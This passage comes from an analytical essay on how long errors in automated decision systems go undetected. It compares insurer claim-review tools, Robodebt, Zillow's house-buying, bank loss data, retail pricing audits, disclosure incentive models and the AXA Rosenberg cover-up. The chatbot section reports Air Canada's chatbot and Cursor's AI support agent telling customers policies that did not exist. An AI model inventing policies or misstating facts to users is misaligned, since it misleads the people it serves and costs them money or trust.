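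By September 2026 the court had not certified the case as a class action, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other patients too. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until December 31 to request certification and set December 2027 as the earliest date for a trial. In September the court extended a deadline for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines, so these dates may have moved. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

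### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna's policies accept as a reason for the test or treatment. It is closer to a lookup table than to a trained model. If the diagnosis is accepted, Cigna can pay the claim automatically. Otherwise the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, who can approve a denial.

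ProPublica and The Capitol Forum exposed Cigna's PxDx system in March 2023. They found that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to a summary by Becker's, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims at a time.

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers say the process speeds up payment of valid claims, and that doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the relevant policy before approving a denial.

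The plaintiffs don't offer an error rate like the one in the UnitedHealth case. The court dismissed their main claim because they could not point to a plan term that required Cigna to pay or barred it from using a system like PxDx. The remaining claims are that, by not having a doctor decide each case individually, Cigna broke its duties to members and violated California law. A denial could therefore be correct under the policy and still be a failure, because the patient was entitled to a proper review and did not get one.

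Cigna had used the system for more than a decade when reporters exposed it, and people at the company knew all along how it worked. A former official who helped design it told ProPublica that staff thought it might fall into a legal grey area, but that Cigna's lawyers said it was OK.

Patients received letters about their denials, but the sums were small. Former employees said in interviews summarised by Consumer Action (2023) that the system focused on tests and treatments costing a few hundred dollars, and that Cigna knew many patients would pay rather than appeal. Someone with a $300 bill has little reason to spend several evenings on an appeal, and no reason to investigate how Cigna handles other people's claims. If 300,000 denials were for $300 each, the total would be $90 million.

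In August 2026, both sides in the California case asked the court to let them argue over class certification between late October 2026 and March 2027, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Trial is set for November 30, 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were unlawful.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted for years without any profit motive. The government wanted to recover overpaid welfare benefits, and from 2016 it largely automated the work. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. It used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it replaced staff judgement just as a claims-review system does.

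The averaging gave wrong results for anyone with an irregular income. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count that A$1,000 as income in each fortnight without work and calculate a debt. The person then had to find old payslips to prove the debt wrong.

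In 2021, a Federal Court judge approving a class-action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

Recipients complained publicly within months of the 2016 rollout. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, began ruling that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal or change its method, and most other recipients never heard of the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Only in November 2019 did the government concede in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and it announced refunds in May 2020. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law.

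Unlike a firm, a government has no shareholders to benefit from the money, but ministers had promised savings and officials had to deliver them, which created a similar pressure. A government also can't lose customers by treating people badly, because they can't go elsewhere. But it answers to parliament, and a royal commission can force officials to testify and produce documents, which is how the public learned of the 2014 advice. Nobody has examined UnitedHealth or Cigna as thoroughly, so we know much less about what their staff knew and when.

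### Zillow's house-buying programme

Zillow, the American property website, started buying houses in 2018 through a programme called Zillow Offers. It made cash offers to owners, did light repairs and resold the houses, usually within months. Zillow wanted a large new source of revenue, so this was a growth use, but the company itself would bear the loss if its software overestimated what a house would sell for.

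A firm that buys houses can lose money even when its forecasts are right on average, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose 100 houses are each worth $300,000, and the software overvalues half of them by $10,000 and undervalues the rest by the same amount. Owners who know what their houses are worth accept the high offers and refuse the low ones. The firm buys 50 houses and overpays by $500,000, although the software's average error is zero. It also misses a possible profit on the other 50.

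In the spring of 2021, American house prices rose faster than Zillow had forecast, and the company made more on each house than it had planned. The Wall Street Journal later reported that managers who wanted to catch up with rivals had pushed Zillow's offers higher. Then price growth slowed. Zillow bought 9,680 houses between July and September, paying more for many of them than it later expected to sell them for.

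On October 18 the company stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year and blamed a backlog of work. On November 2 it announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the recorded value of its houses by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on houses it had yet to take over. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected.

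An accounting rule helped expose the error. A firm that holds goods for sale has to value them at the lower of what it paid and what it expects to receive after selling costs. Zillow therefore had to recognise the loss before it sold the houses. As a listed company, it also had to publish quarterly results, and US securities law required it to disclose a loss large enough to matter to investors. The public learned about the overpayments one to four months after the purchases.

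This fits the view that firms find errors sooner when they bear the loss. Zillow's forecasts had already been wrong in the spring, when prices rose more than it expected. That error increased its profit, and Zillow responded by buying more houses. A similar error in the other direction led it to close the programme within months. The system, its purpose and the managers were the same both times, so it seems to have mattered a great deal whether the error made or lost Zillow money.

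Disclosure also didn't settle what Zillow's managers knew. Investors sued, alleging that Zillow had misled them about how it was pricing its offers. Zillow denied the allegation.

Zillow's loss was easier to see than a lead-scoring model's missed buyers, because each house had a purchase price and, later, a sale price.

### Two chatbots with the wrong policy

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounted fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, as another page of its website explained. Moffatt bought tickets and applied for the refund, which Air Canada refused.

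Moffatt had kept a screenshot. In February 2023, after seeing it, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could correct the chatbot. The airline still refused to pay. It argued before a British Columbia tribunal that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said, an argument the tribunal summarised as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

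The chatbot was a cost-cutting system whose error hurt a customer, and so was nH Predict if the plaintiffs are right. The airline knew about the chatbot's error within about three months of the conversation, because the customer could compare its answer with the official policy and easily see that they disagreed. But an insurer can spend years defending its answer on whether an elderly patient needs another two weeks of rehabilitation, because that is a matter of medical judgement.

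We don't know how long the chatbot had been giving the wrong answer, or how many other customers accepted a refusal. The error may also have won the airline a sale, which again shows that cost-cutting and growth uses can be hard to separate.

Cursor, an AI programming tool, had a similar problem in April 2025. Users found that moving to a second computer logged them out of the first. When one of them asked why, an AI support agent named Sam replied that a subscription covered only one device, but Cursor had no such policy. The user posted the answer on Reddit, and others said that they were cancelling their subscriptions.

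Within hours the company replied that Sam was wrong. Michael Truell, one of its founders, apologised and said that the company had refunded the user and would label AI replies in future. The real cause of the logouts was a technical change.

Cursor's users could notice the fault much more easily than the insurers' patients could, because it affected many of them at about the same time, they already talked to one another online, and they could compare the replies they got. They could also leave, so their losses became the company's losses almost at once. An invented policy that affected one customer a month might have lasted far longer.

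### Comparing the cases

The table lists these six cases alongside the three hidden pricing practices. The last column shows how long after the start of the system or practice people outside the organisation learned of the problem, unless the entry gives another period.

| Case | Purpose | Who bore most of the loss at first | Who discovered or exposed it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Cost-cutting | Patients (alleged) | Reporters | About 3 years 8 months |
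| PxDx | Cost-cutting | Patients (alleged) | Reporters | More than 10 years |
| Robodebt | Cost-cutting | Benefit recipients | Recipients | Months to public complaints, over 3 years to the government's concession |
| Air Canada | Cost-cutting | A customer | The same customer | 3 months from the conversation to the airline's admission (start of error unknown) |
| Cursor | Cost-cutting | Users | Users | Hours from a public post to a correction (start of error unknown) |
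| Zillow Offers | Growth | The firm | The firm | 1 to 4 months from the purchases |
| RealPage | Growth | Tenants (alleged) | Reporters | Up to about 20 years, though RealPage advertised the product |
| Project Nessie | Growth | Shoppers (alleged) | A regulator | About 8 years |
| Instacart | Growth | Shoppers who saw higher prices | Consumer and campaign groups | Just under 3 years at most |

In these cases, whether a system was meant to cut costs or raise revenue doesn't explain well how long its failures stayed hidden. Cost-cutting systems had both the fastest correction and one of the longest delays. nH Predict, a cost-cutting system, escaped wide attention for longer than Instacart's price tests, even though patients know when an insurer refuses to pay and shoppers couldn't see one another's prices.

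Who bears the loss predicts how quickly an error comes to light somewhat better than whether the system was meant to raise revenue or cut costs. Zillow bore its own loss, and it found and disclosed a very large error within months. Most of the systems that allegedly cost outsiders money ran for years. But the errors at Air Canada and Cursor came out quickly, even though customers bore the loss at first.

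The best explanation for that difference is how easily the victims could prove that something was wrong. A patient sees a denial but may not be able to show that it was mistaken, and can't tell whether the insurer makes the same mistake with thousands of others. Moffatt and the Cursor users had a written statement and a policy that contradicted it. Even proof may not be enough. Under Robodebt, some recipients proved to a tribunal that their debts were wrong, but the government kept sending the same demands to other people.

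A more basic problem with the comparison is that in the cases that lasted for years, people inside the organisation generally knew how the system worked, although they may not have thought it was doing anything wrong. Air Canada, Cursor and Zillow are the clearest cases of a system doing something its owner did not intend, and all three came to light within months of the events we know about. The long durations show that outsiders are slow to learn about a practice that costs them money, but not that firms are slow to detect errors at customers' expense, which the strongest form of the claim requires.

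Famous cases also don't represent all cases. The table omits errors that nobody discovered, so its durations are misleading too. For example, if firms found 90 of 100 claims errors but only 20 of 100 pricing errors, each after about a month, a table of known cases would show the same delay for both.

The sample is also biased toward large or long-lasting failures. Reporters and lawyers look for failures that hurt many people for a long time, so a claims error that an insurer fixed in a week would probably not become famous. Zillow made the news because it lost so much money. A firm that overpaid by $50,000 for a few houses would not have had to report the loss to investors separately.

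With nine cases, reclassifying one or two could also change the result. Zillow's is the only growth system in the table that mainly hurt its own firm, and the table has no cost-cutting system that did so, such as a chatbot that paid refunds customers weren't owed. It also has no matched pair of equally visible errors, one from each type of system, that would test the effect of purpose alone.

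## How long errors last when customers bear the loss

Nine well-known cases can't show how long ordinary errors last. Two much larger datasets provide better evidence, although neither is about AI. Banks have recorded when hundreds of thousands of costly events began and when staff discovered them. Inspectors in American shops have counted how many checkout prices are too high and too low, which indirectly tests whether shops correct undercharges faster than overcharges.

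### How quickly banks discover their losses

ORX, an association of financial firms, collects records of its members' operational losses, which come from failed processes, misconduct, system faults or outside events rather than bad loans or falling markets. *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 700,000 of these losses at 74 large banks between 2002 and 2017. Each record has three dates: when the event happened, when staff became aware of it, and when the bank entered the loss in its accounts. The table gives the average number of days between them.

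| Type of event | From occurrence to discovery | From discovery to entry in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Improper business practices | 566 | 261 |
| Internal fraud | 299 | 149 |
| Transaction processing | 254 | 143 |
| Employee-related | 165 | 448 |
| External fraud | 117 | 81 |
| Technology failures | 77 | 63 |
| Disasters | 60 | 132 |
| All events | 251 | 184 |

The business-practices category covers losses from a product's design and from failures to meet a professional obligation to clients, such as selling them unsuitable products. Clients often bear the loss at first, and the bank pays later through refunds, settlements or fines. Banks took more than twice as long to discover these events as transaction errors, and about seven times as long as technology failures. We would expect this if firms are slower to find errors that other people pay for.

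However, banks also took 299 days to discover internal fraud, which often takes money from the bank itself. Employees have a strong reason to hide theft, so a loss can go undetected for a long time even when the firm bears it.

Averages also exaggerate the differences if a few events stay hidden for many years. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore estimated how likely banks were to discover each type of event at a given time if they hadn't already, allowing for the region, the year and the size of the bank. On this measure, a business-practices event was about half as likely to be discovered as a technology failure, and about 80% as likely as a transaction error. If those chances stayed constant, business-practices events would last about twice as long as technology failures, not seven times as long. The rest of the gap probably reflects where and when the events happened, and a minority that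 took a very long time to discover.

Better supervision may also help banks discover events sooner. Banks in North America took an average of 146 days to discover an event, compared with 403 in Western Europe. Aldasoro and colleagues also used an index of the quality of bank supervision that runs from 0 to 1. When a region's score rose by 0.1, its banks discovered events at about 2.4 times the previous rate, although other things may also have changed there.

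### Losses that never came back to the bank

An event enters the ORX data only if it cost the bank at least €20,000. If a bank overcharged its clients and nobody ever challenged it, the bank lost nothing and the overcharge isn't in the data. These errors are the most relevant to the claim, and leaving them out probably makes the average lag for errors at clients' expense look too short.

The €20,000 minimum can also make the lag look too long, because the data omit small overcharges that banks corrected quickly. Suppose a software fault overcharges clients by €1,000 a day until the bank finds it and refunds them. The fault has to run for 20 days before the refund is large enough to count, whereas a single €50,000 payment to the wrong account counts at once.

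A more serious problem is that the business-practices category includes deliberate misconduct. ORX defines it as covering "unintentional or negligent" failures, but Aldasoro and colleagues say it includes aggressive selling, misuse of confidential information and "churning" (trading excessively in a client's account, usually to earn commission). A salesperson who does this knows about it the same day, so the discovery date shows when someone else at the bank found out. Some of the largest losses in the data came from banks that missold mortgage-backed securities around 2005 and 2006 and recorded the losses only years later, after regulators had imposed heavy fines.

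So the 566 days partly measure how long people can conceal what they are doing. Transaction errors are more like a fault in pricing software, but the published average combines errors that hurt clients with those that hurt the bank.

ORX's database has since grown to 1,292,110 events. *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data* (2026), its public summary, reports that total losses at 79 banks fell to a five-year low in 2025 but gives no discovery times, so the figures for 2002 to 2017 appear to be the latest available.

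### Breaches that cost Australian customers money

Australian financial firms must report significant breaches of their main legal duties to their regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), even if the breaches cost them nothing. These reports fill part of the gap in the ORX data. ASIC's *Insights from the reportable situations regime* (2024) covers 12,298 reports from the year to June 2024. The median time from the start of a breach to the start of the firm's investigation was 73 days, but the mean was 415, because some breaches lasted many years.

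Breaches that affected more customers took much longer to find. The median time to find a breach was 49 days when it affected one customer, 328 days when it affected between 100 and 999, and 873 days when it affected 100,000 or more. This could be because a fault reaches more customers the longer it runs, or because faults affecting many customers tend to be in the firm's systems, where staff who deal with one customer at a time don't notice them. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

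Firms were also less likely to find a breach themselves if it cost customers money. Their own staff and checks found 58% of these breaches, compared with 73% of all breaches. Firms learned of 28% from customer complaints, compared with about 16% of all breaches. Some difference is natural, since people who have lost nothing have less reason to complain. But firms depend more on complaints when customers are losing money, and many of the losses may be too small to prompt one. Reported losses averaged about A$99 per customer (A$286.4 million across 2.9 million customers).

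These figures show that some errors at customers' expense last for years, but not whether they last longer than errors at the firm's expense, because ASIC collects no matching records of errors that cost only the firm. The figures also rely on dates that firms report themselves, and 21 firms submitted 62% of the reports.

An earlier ASIC review of 12 financial groups found that they took an average of 1,517 days to discover a significant breach, according to SMS Magazine. A shorter average in newer data wouldn't necessarily mean that firms have become faster, because the reporting rules have changed since then. ASIC's *Reportable situations data dashboard* (2026) counts 11,838 reports in the year to June 2026, but since June 2025 firms have not had to report certain small breaches that they fix within 60 days. Removing these quick corrections will tend to lengthen the average lag even if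 firms are no slower than before.

### What a count of wrong prices can show

Bank records and breach reports include only the problems that somebody discovered. Shop inspections find wrong prices that the shop doesn't know about, because an inspector scans items picked at random and compares the price in the shop's computer with the posted price.

One inspection can't show how long an error has lasted, but a count of errors in both directions gives a clue. The number of errors present on any day depends on how often new ones appear and how long they last:

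errors present = new errors per week × average number of weeks each one lasts

Suppose a shop makes 10 overcharges and 10 undercharges every week. It corrects undercharges after one week, because they cost it money, and overcharges after two. An inspector who checked every price would find 10 undercharges and 20 overcharges. So if shops make both errors equally often but correct undercharges faster, most of the uncorrected errors should be overcharges.

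### Overcharges and undercharges at the till

Several American studies have counted both. The FTC's *Price Check* (1996) and *Price Check II* (1998) reported inspections of 294 and 1,033 shops respectively. Clodfelter's *An examination of pricing accuracy at retail stores that use scanners* (2004) analysed four years of inspectors' reports from nine states.

| Study | Items checked | Overcharged | Undercharged |
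|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 1996 | 17,298 in seven states | 2.24% | 2.58% |
| FTC, 1998 | 107,096 in 36 states and the US Virgin Islands | 1.70% | 1.65% |
| Clodfelter, 2004 | Reports from nine states | 1.65% | 2.21% |

These results don't fit the claim. Overcharges slightly outnumbered undercharges in 1998, but undercharges were more common in the other two studies. The average undercharge in 1998 was also larger, at $5.28 compared with $3.20 for an overcharge, so the undercharges that inspectors found totalled $9,339 and the overcharges $5,841. If managers noticed every error that cost them money, they should have corrected these large undercharges first.

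The newest survey, by contrast, found overcharges more often than undercharges. *2024 NCWM National Price Verification Survey Report*, by Brooks, Dolan and colleagues, covers 7,462 inspections of 419,237 prices in 26 states in early 2024. Inspectors found at least one overcharge in 32% of inspections and at least one undercharge in 26%. Inspections with more overcharges than undercharges were 40% more common than those with more undercharges. Most types of shop still had about equal numbers of each, but convenience stores and car-parts shops had noticeably more overcharges.

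This might mean that shops have become slower to correct overcharges, but inflation could also explain it. If a price rises from $4 to $5 in the computer and nobody replaces the shelf label, the customer pays $1 more than the price on the shelf. American prices had risen quickly in the preceding years, so shops may have made more of these errors.

### Why sale items lean towards overcharges

The 1998 study's results for discounted goods fit the claim much better. Inspectors found 1,008 overcharges and 566 undercharges on sale items, so nearly two-thirds of those errors were at the customer's expense. On other items, they found more undercharges (1,100) than overcharges (691).

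But ordinary forgetfulness could produce both patterns. Suppose a $10 item goes on sale for $8. If staff put up the sign but forget to change the computer, customers pay $10 for an item marked $8. The same happens if the sale ends and staff reset the computer but leave the sign up. Both count as overcharges on a sale item. If staff remove the sign but forget to reset the computer, customers pay $8 for an item marked $10. That counts as an undercharge on a non-sale item, because the item no longer looks discounted.

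The causes inspectors recorded are consistent with this. Wrong prices in the computer accounted for 32% of the overcharges on sale items, and missing, outdated or otherwise faulty signs for 30%. The inspection method also adds to the imbalance, because inspectors count an overcharge if any posted price is lower than the price charged, and a sale item may have a label, a sign and an advertisement.

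So the sale items are weak evidence for the claim. They would be stronger evidence if the study had recorded how long each error had lasted, or how many errors of each kind shops had already corrected.

### Why an even balance may mislead

The overall results are not strong evidence against the claim either, partly because the law gives shops an extra incentive to correct overcharges. In most states, inspectors count errors in both directions when they decide how often to visit a shop, but impose fines only for overcharges. According to the FTC's 1996 study, Michigan also required shops to pay an overcharged customer ten times the difference, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $5. The prospect of receiving $3 might lead a customer to report a 30-cent overcharge they would otherwise ignore.

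Outside checks may reduce overcharges more than undercharges. When Seattle began regular inspections in 1994, shops overcharged on 4% of items and got 6.7% of prices wrong in total. By 1996 the figures were 1.4% and 3.7%. Undercharges, which make up the rest of the errors, therefore fell only from about 2.7% to 2.3%, while overcharges fell by nearly two-thirds. Overcharges went from being more common than undercharges to less common, though without a comparison city we can't be sure that the inspections caused the change. The nearly even national figures may partly reflect years of inspections like these.

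Another problem is that shops may change hundreds of prices a week, so many wrong prices disappear before anyone notices them. Suppose the next price change removes an error after four weeks on average, and that without price changes, staff would take an average of 20 weeks to find an undercharge and 40 to find an overcharge. If the chance of each event stays the same from week to week, the average undercharge lasts 3.3 weeks and the average overcharge 3.6. If both errors arose equally often, an inspector would find only 9% more overcharges than undercharges, even though staff detect undercharges twice as fast. A small difference in how often the two errors arise could easily hide that gap.

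### Customers who can check the charge

The posted price probably explains much of the difference between shops and banks. A shopper who is charged more than the label says can point to it and ask for the money back, but one who is charged less has no reason to mention it. So customers help the shop find overcharges, while the shop has to find most undercharges itself. This may offset the shop's greater interest in finding undercharges. It could also explain why the undercharges that remained in 1998 were larger than the overcharges, since customers are more likely to complain about a $10 overcharge than one of 20 cents.

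Bank clients can compare a fee with the contract, but if their investments perform badly, they can't easily tell whether the bank gave unsuitable advice or the market fell. A coding error at the investment manager AXA Rosenberg cost clients money, and they could not have detected it from their returns alone.

Shops and banks also differ in other ways. Some bank staff deliberately missold investments, while few shop assistants mislabel goods on purpose. Shop prices also expire sooner than most financial products. The comparison is consistent with posted prices making overcharges end sooner, but it can't show how much of the difference they explain.

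### Prices with no label to compare

When AI sets individual prices that shoppers can't compare with anyone else's, a shop inspection would not reveal a pricing error. If a pricing model misreads a record and offers a customer $65 instead of $60, the charge still matches the price on the screen, so the firm would pass the inspection.

Frequent price changes may not help either. A wrong shelf label disappears when staff print the next one, but a fault in a pricing model can affect every new price until someone corrects the model. Overcharges from such a fault therefore probably last longer than scanner errors, and their duration may be closer to that of the bank errors that clients could not see. The 566-day average can't predict how long they last, though, because it includes deliberate misconduct and leaves out everything that never cost the bank money.

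If a firm logs every price its software sets, then once it finds a fault, it can work out when the fault began and whether customers paid too much or too little. A regulator could collect this information from many firms and compare how long overcharges and undercharges went undetected in the same kind of system. Estimating how many faults remain undiscovered would also require recalculating a random sample of prices from each firm's own rules and customer records.

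## Why firms report so few AI failures

A firm that finds a fault in its pricing model can leave the fault alone, fix it without telling anyone, or fix it and tell the people who lost money. A quiet fix protects future customers, but customers who have already paid too much get nothing back.

### Three choices after finding an error

Suppose a pricing error costs customers money, and the firm works out what each choice is likely to cost it. If it keeps the error, it earns a further *G*, but there is a chance *q* that outsiders catch it, and then it pays *S* in fines, refunds and lost business. If it fixes the error quietly, the chance falls to *q′* and the penalty to *S′*, because the error is over and harder to trace. Disclosure costs *r* for certain, mostly in refunds and embarrassment. The expected costs are:

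- keeping the error: *q* × *S* − *G*
- fixing it quietly: *q′* × *S′*
- disclosing it: *r*

In the invented example below, *S* is $10 million, *S′* is $6 million and *r* is $3 million.

| What the error still earns | Chance of getting caught (kept / quietly fixed) | Keep it | Fix it quietly | Disclose it | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 40% / 20% | $2.0 million | $1.2 million | $3.0 million | Quiet fix |
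| $3 million | 40% / 20% | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $3.0 million | Keep it |
| $2 million | 60% / 60% | $4.0 million | $3.6 million | $3.0 million | Disclose it |

With these penalties, disclosing an error costs the firm less than quietly fixing it only if outsiders have a more than 50% chance of finding the error after the firm has corrected it. Harsher penalties for keeping an error don't change that. If *S* doubled to $20 million in the first row, keeping the error would cost $6 million instead of $2 million, but the quiet fix would still be the cheapest choice.

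Few managers would write such a calculation down, and some would tell customers about a failure because they thought it was the right thing to do. The model describes only the financial pressure they are under.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the system was meant to raise revenue or cut costs. An overcharge and a wrongly refused insurance claim both have a positive *G*. But the chance of getting caught may differ. Suppose each error would earn a further $2 million, but outsiders have a 10% chance of catching the overcharge and a 50% chance of catching the refusals, because patients can see them. On average, keeping the overcharge leaves the firm $1 million better off, while keeping the refusals costs it $3 million. The firm would do better to fix the refusals quietly if that halved the chance of getting caught. Overcharges would then last longer only because they are harder to see.

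A firm will normally also keep quiet about an error that hurts only itself. If a lead-scoring system misses good prospects, the firm gains by fixing it and has no reason to tell the public. Zillow's losses on houses were an exception because they were large enough to matter to its investors. So a shortage of reports isn't evidence that firms are more likely to hide errors that hurt customers. The model predicts few reports of either kind of error, and that the two kinds differ only in which ones the firm fails to fix.

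### Making it cheaper to confess

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) asked how a regulator should treat people who report their own harmful acts. In their model, an inspector examines each person with probability *p* and fines offenders an amount *s*. Anyone who confesses before being examined pays a smaller amount, *r*, and avoids examination. Offenders confess if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*, their expected fine if they say nothing.

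Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms have broken a rule, the fine is $10 million, and the inspector examines 40% of firms. The inspector makes 400 inspections and, on average, catches 40 offenders and collects $400 million. If the regulator instead accepts $4 million from anyone who confesses, all 100 offenders come forward and pay the same $400 million. The inspector then examines only 40% of the other 900 firms, or 360. Breaking the rule still costs a firm the same on average, so the discount doesn't encourage offences. Firms that dislike risk also gain, because they swap an uncertain fine for a certain one.

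By this rule, the firm in the first row of the table should disclose the error. Disclosure would cost it $3 million, which is less than 40% of $10 million. It stays quiet because the error is still earning money and a quiet fix cuts both the penalty and the chance of paying it. Kaplow and Shavell's offenders have neither advantage, and either one is enough to make silence cheaper than disclosure.

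A regulator may not be able to offer a big enough discount either. Disclosure would have to cost the firm less than $1.2 million to beat the quiet fix. If refunds and lost customers make up $2 million of the $3 million cost of disclosure, the firm would prefer silence even if the regulator waived the entire fine. The alternatives are to raise the penalty for a hidden correction above $15 million or to make such corrections easier to find, for example by requiring firms to keep logs of their prices.

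### Penalties that discourage a firm from looking

The discussion so far covers errors the firm knows about. A firm can't report an error it hasn't found, and penalties can affect how hard it looks for errors.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, studied firms that are liable for their employees' wrongdoing. Monitoring deters some employees, which lowers the firm's expected penalties (the "deterrent effect"). But it also produces evidence that the authorities may obtain, which makes the firm more likely to be penalized for the wrongdoing that still happens (the "liability enhancement effect").

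In their example, five employees break the law if nobody monitors them, and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each offence. If the penalty for each detected offence is *F*, the firm expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × *F*, or *F*. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the firm expects to pay 1.5*F* plus the cost of monitoring. The firm therefore saves money by not monitoring, although monitoring would prevent two of the five offences, and a higher penalty would increase the saving.

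Monitoring doesn't always backfire like this. Arlen and Kraakman also give a case in which it cuts the number of offences from five to two and raises the chance of detection to one in three. The firm's expected penalty falls by a third, but offences fall by 60%, so the firm still has much less incentive to monitor than the benefit to everyone else would justify.

They mainly discuss deliberate wrongdoing by employees, but they say their basic conclusions also hold for unintentional wrongs under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was. Their argument may apply even more strongly to software faults, because the prospect of an audit can't deter a coding error the way recording phone calls may deter a broker from misconduct. A firm that audits its prices can therefore reduce its liability only by finding faults sooner and stopping them, and the audit also creates a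 record of every overcharge it finds.

This gives some support to the claim that errors at customers' expense are better hidden, and it applies to finding errors as well as reporting them. A firm can recover its own money by looking for undercharges, but looking for overcharges may lead mostly to refunds and fines. However, the same reasoning applies to an insurer deciding whether to recheck claims it has refused, so it favours the view that who bears the loss matters more than whether the system is meant to raise revenue or cut costs.

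Arlen and Kraakman propose making penalties depend partly on whether the firm monitored itself properly. If a firm that fails to do so expects to pay twice the cost of monitoring, and one that does so pays no penalty, monitoring is cheaper. They prefer a mixed system in which penalties are high and careful firms get a reduction but still pay for the harm. If careful firms didn't pay for the harm, they would have no reason to limit a harmful line of business.

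A court can enforce a duty to monitor only if it knows what proper monitoring is. That is fairly clear for a broker's phone calls, but much less so for a model that sets a different price for each customer. Arlen and Kraakman think that even a badly defined duty is usually better than none, because it will lead firms to do some monitoring.

### A coding error at AXA Rosenberg

The investment manager AXA Rosenberg invested its clients' money using a computer model that made decisions largely without human involvement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) gives the fullest account of the firm's coding error. The firm settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

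The model had three parts. One estimated which shares were good value, and another estimated risks, including the risk of holding too much of one industry or country. A third part, the optimizer, weighed the two sets of estimates and recommended a portfolio. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new version of the risk model. Some of its components sent the optimizer decimals and others sent percentages, and the programmers who linked the two parts failed to convert one into the other. As a result, the optimizer gave far too little weight to the risks that many shares have in common. (Court papers in a later lawsuit date the programmers' mistake to January 2007, according to Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011).)

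The firm's simulations before the launch didn't detect the error, and nobody independent checked the programmers' work. An employee found it in June 2009, about 26 months after the launch, because the existing model produced unexpected results when compared with the next version.

The employee wanted to fix the error immediately, but Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, decided to wait until the next version came out. He told the staff who knew about the error to keep quiet, and specifically not to tell the global chief investment officer. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) reports that Rosenberg owned or controlled 21% of the parent company, received large payments from clients' fees, and ordered no analysis of how much harm the error had done.

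Clients had already complained that their portfolios were performing badly and held too much of certain industries. A team in London had been testing the model because of these complaints since at least the beginning of 2009. In July the firm told one client that market volatility was to blame, and in August it told another that the risk controls were working.

By then the London team was close to finding the error, and in early September some of the staff who knew about it admitted that it existed. On September 24 the investment committee approved a change that corrected the model for portfolios managed in the United States, although some members didn't know that it fixed an error. In October a director asked about the model's performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The firm corrected the model for the remaining portfolios by early November.

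In late November an employee told the global chief executive about the error. The company began an internal investigation in December and took legal advice on whether it had to disclose the error. The investigation ended in mid-March 2010, around the time the SEC told the firm to expect an examination. The examiners arrived on March 31, and the firm told them about the error at the end of that day. It told clients on April 15. In its letter, which Charette quotes in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, it wrote that these shared risks had been "significantly underrepresented".

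The error affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million. The firm repaid that amount and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. A Guam pension fund argued in a separate suit that $217 million was far too little. In November 2011, AXA Rosenberg agreed to pay a further $65 million to settle private litigation over the error.

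The firm made all three choices in the reporting model in turn. Rosenberg left the error in place from June to September, the firm fixed it quietly that autumn, and it disclosed the error only when an SEC examination made discovery much more likely. The examination may not have been the only reason for the disclosure, since the chief executive had already ordered an investigation and taken legal advice.

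The penalties gave the firm little financial reason to come forward sooner. Suppose it would have owed clients the same $217 million if it had told them in June 2009. With the $25 million penalty, getting caught cost $242 million, so silence was cheaper on average unless the chance of exposure was above about 90%. If the $65 million settlement also resulted from the concealment, the threshold falls to about 71%. This calculation leaves out the clients the firm might have lost by admitting the error, and the larger number it might have lost if they found out it had hidden the error.

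People within the firm also wanted different things. The employee who found the error wanted to correct it, Rosenberg didn't, and the chief executive didn't know about it for five months. Company policy required staff to tell top managers about any control failure that had lost $25,000 or might lose $100,000, so the people who knew about the error had broken the firm's own rules. The secret became harder to keep as more employees learned of it. According to the SEC (2012), one senior executive had argued for telling the chief executive and later cooperated fully with investigators, and the agency took no action against that person.

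AXA Rosenberg is a clear example of a firm that detected and hid an error at its customers' expense, but the error didn't raise revenue. The firm lost nothing directly when portfolios did badly, but poor results were making clients unhappy, which threatened its fees. The firm took more than two years to find the error and less than ten months after that to tell clients, so most of the delay came before anyone there knew about the error.

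### What companies tell their investors

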